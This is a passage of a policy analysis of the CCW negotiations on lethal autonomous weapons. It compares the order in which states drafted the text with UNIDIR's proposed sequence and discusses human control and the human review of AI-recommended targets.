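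Readers could indeed confuse recommendations with duties, but drafters can address that by separating the two, without deleting the recommendations. It is also disputed whether existing law requires that a person be able to act after launch. Austria wanted legal clarity to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

### The order in which states built the text

Unlike UNIDIR, the report presents the task-based description before the human role, though the technical measures still come late.

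States have followed UNIDIR's order only in part. They affirmed human responsibility in 2018 and named the tasks of concern in 2019. Their 2023 report, as Digital Watch records, included limits on targets, duration and scope, well before they had agreed on a characterization. These steps loosely resemble UNIDIR's order, but the 2024 rolling text opened with a characterization, and in 2025 the chair covered human control and the critical functions in a single background paper. With a day and a half left in the September 2026 session, he kept both paragraph 25 and the paragraphs on the human role out of the general reading because neither was settled. In 2026 the CCW was still discussing concerns, characteristics and definitions "concurrently rather than sequentially", as UNIDIR had observed in 2017.

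The GGE described the weapons first and then tied the human role to them, which has the drawback of excluding software that recommends targets to hurried officers. Under UNIDIR's plan, states would have begun with the human role in the use of force generally, and then looked for tasks that threaten it. Recommending targets in this way would have been an obvious candidate.

States might not have agreed on much if they had followed UNIDIR's order. The description let each government see roughly which of its weapons the rules would affect. Without it, many would probably have accepted nothing firmer than the 2018 principle. Negotiators could still gain some of the benefits of UNIDIR's order by restoring the deleted rule on human review of AI-identified targets and applying it beyond LAWS.
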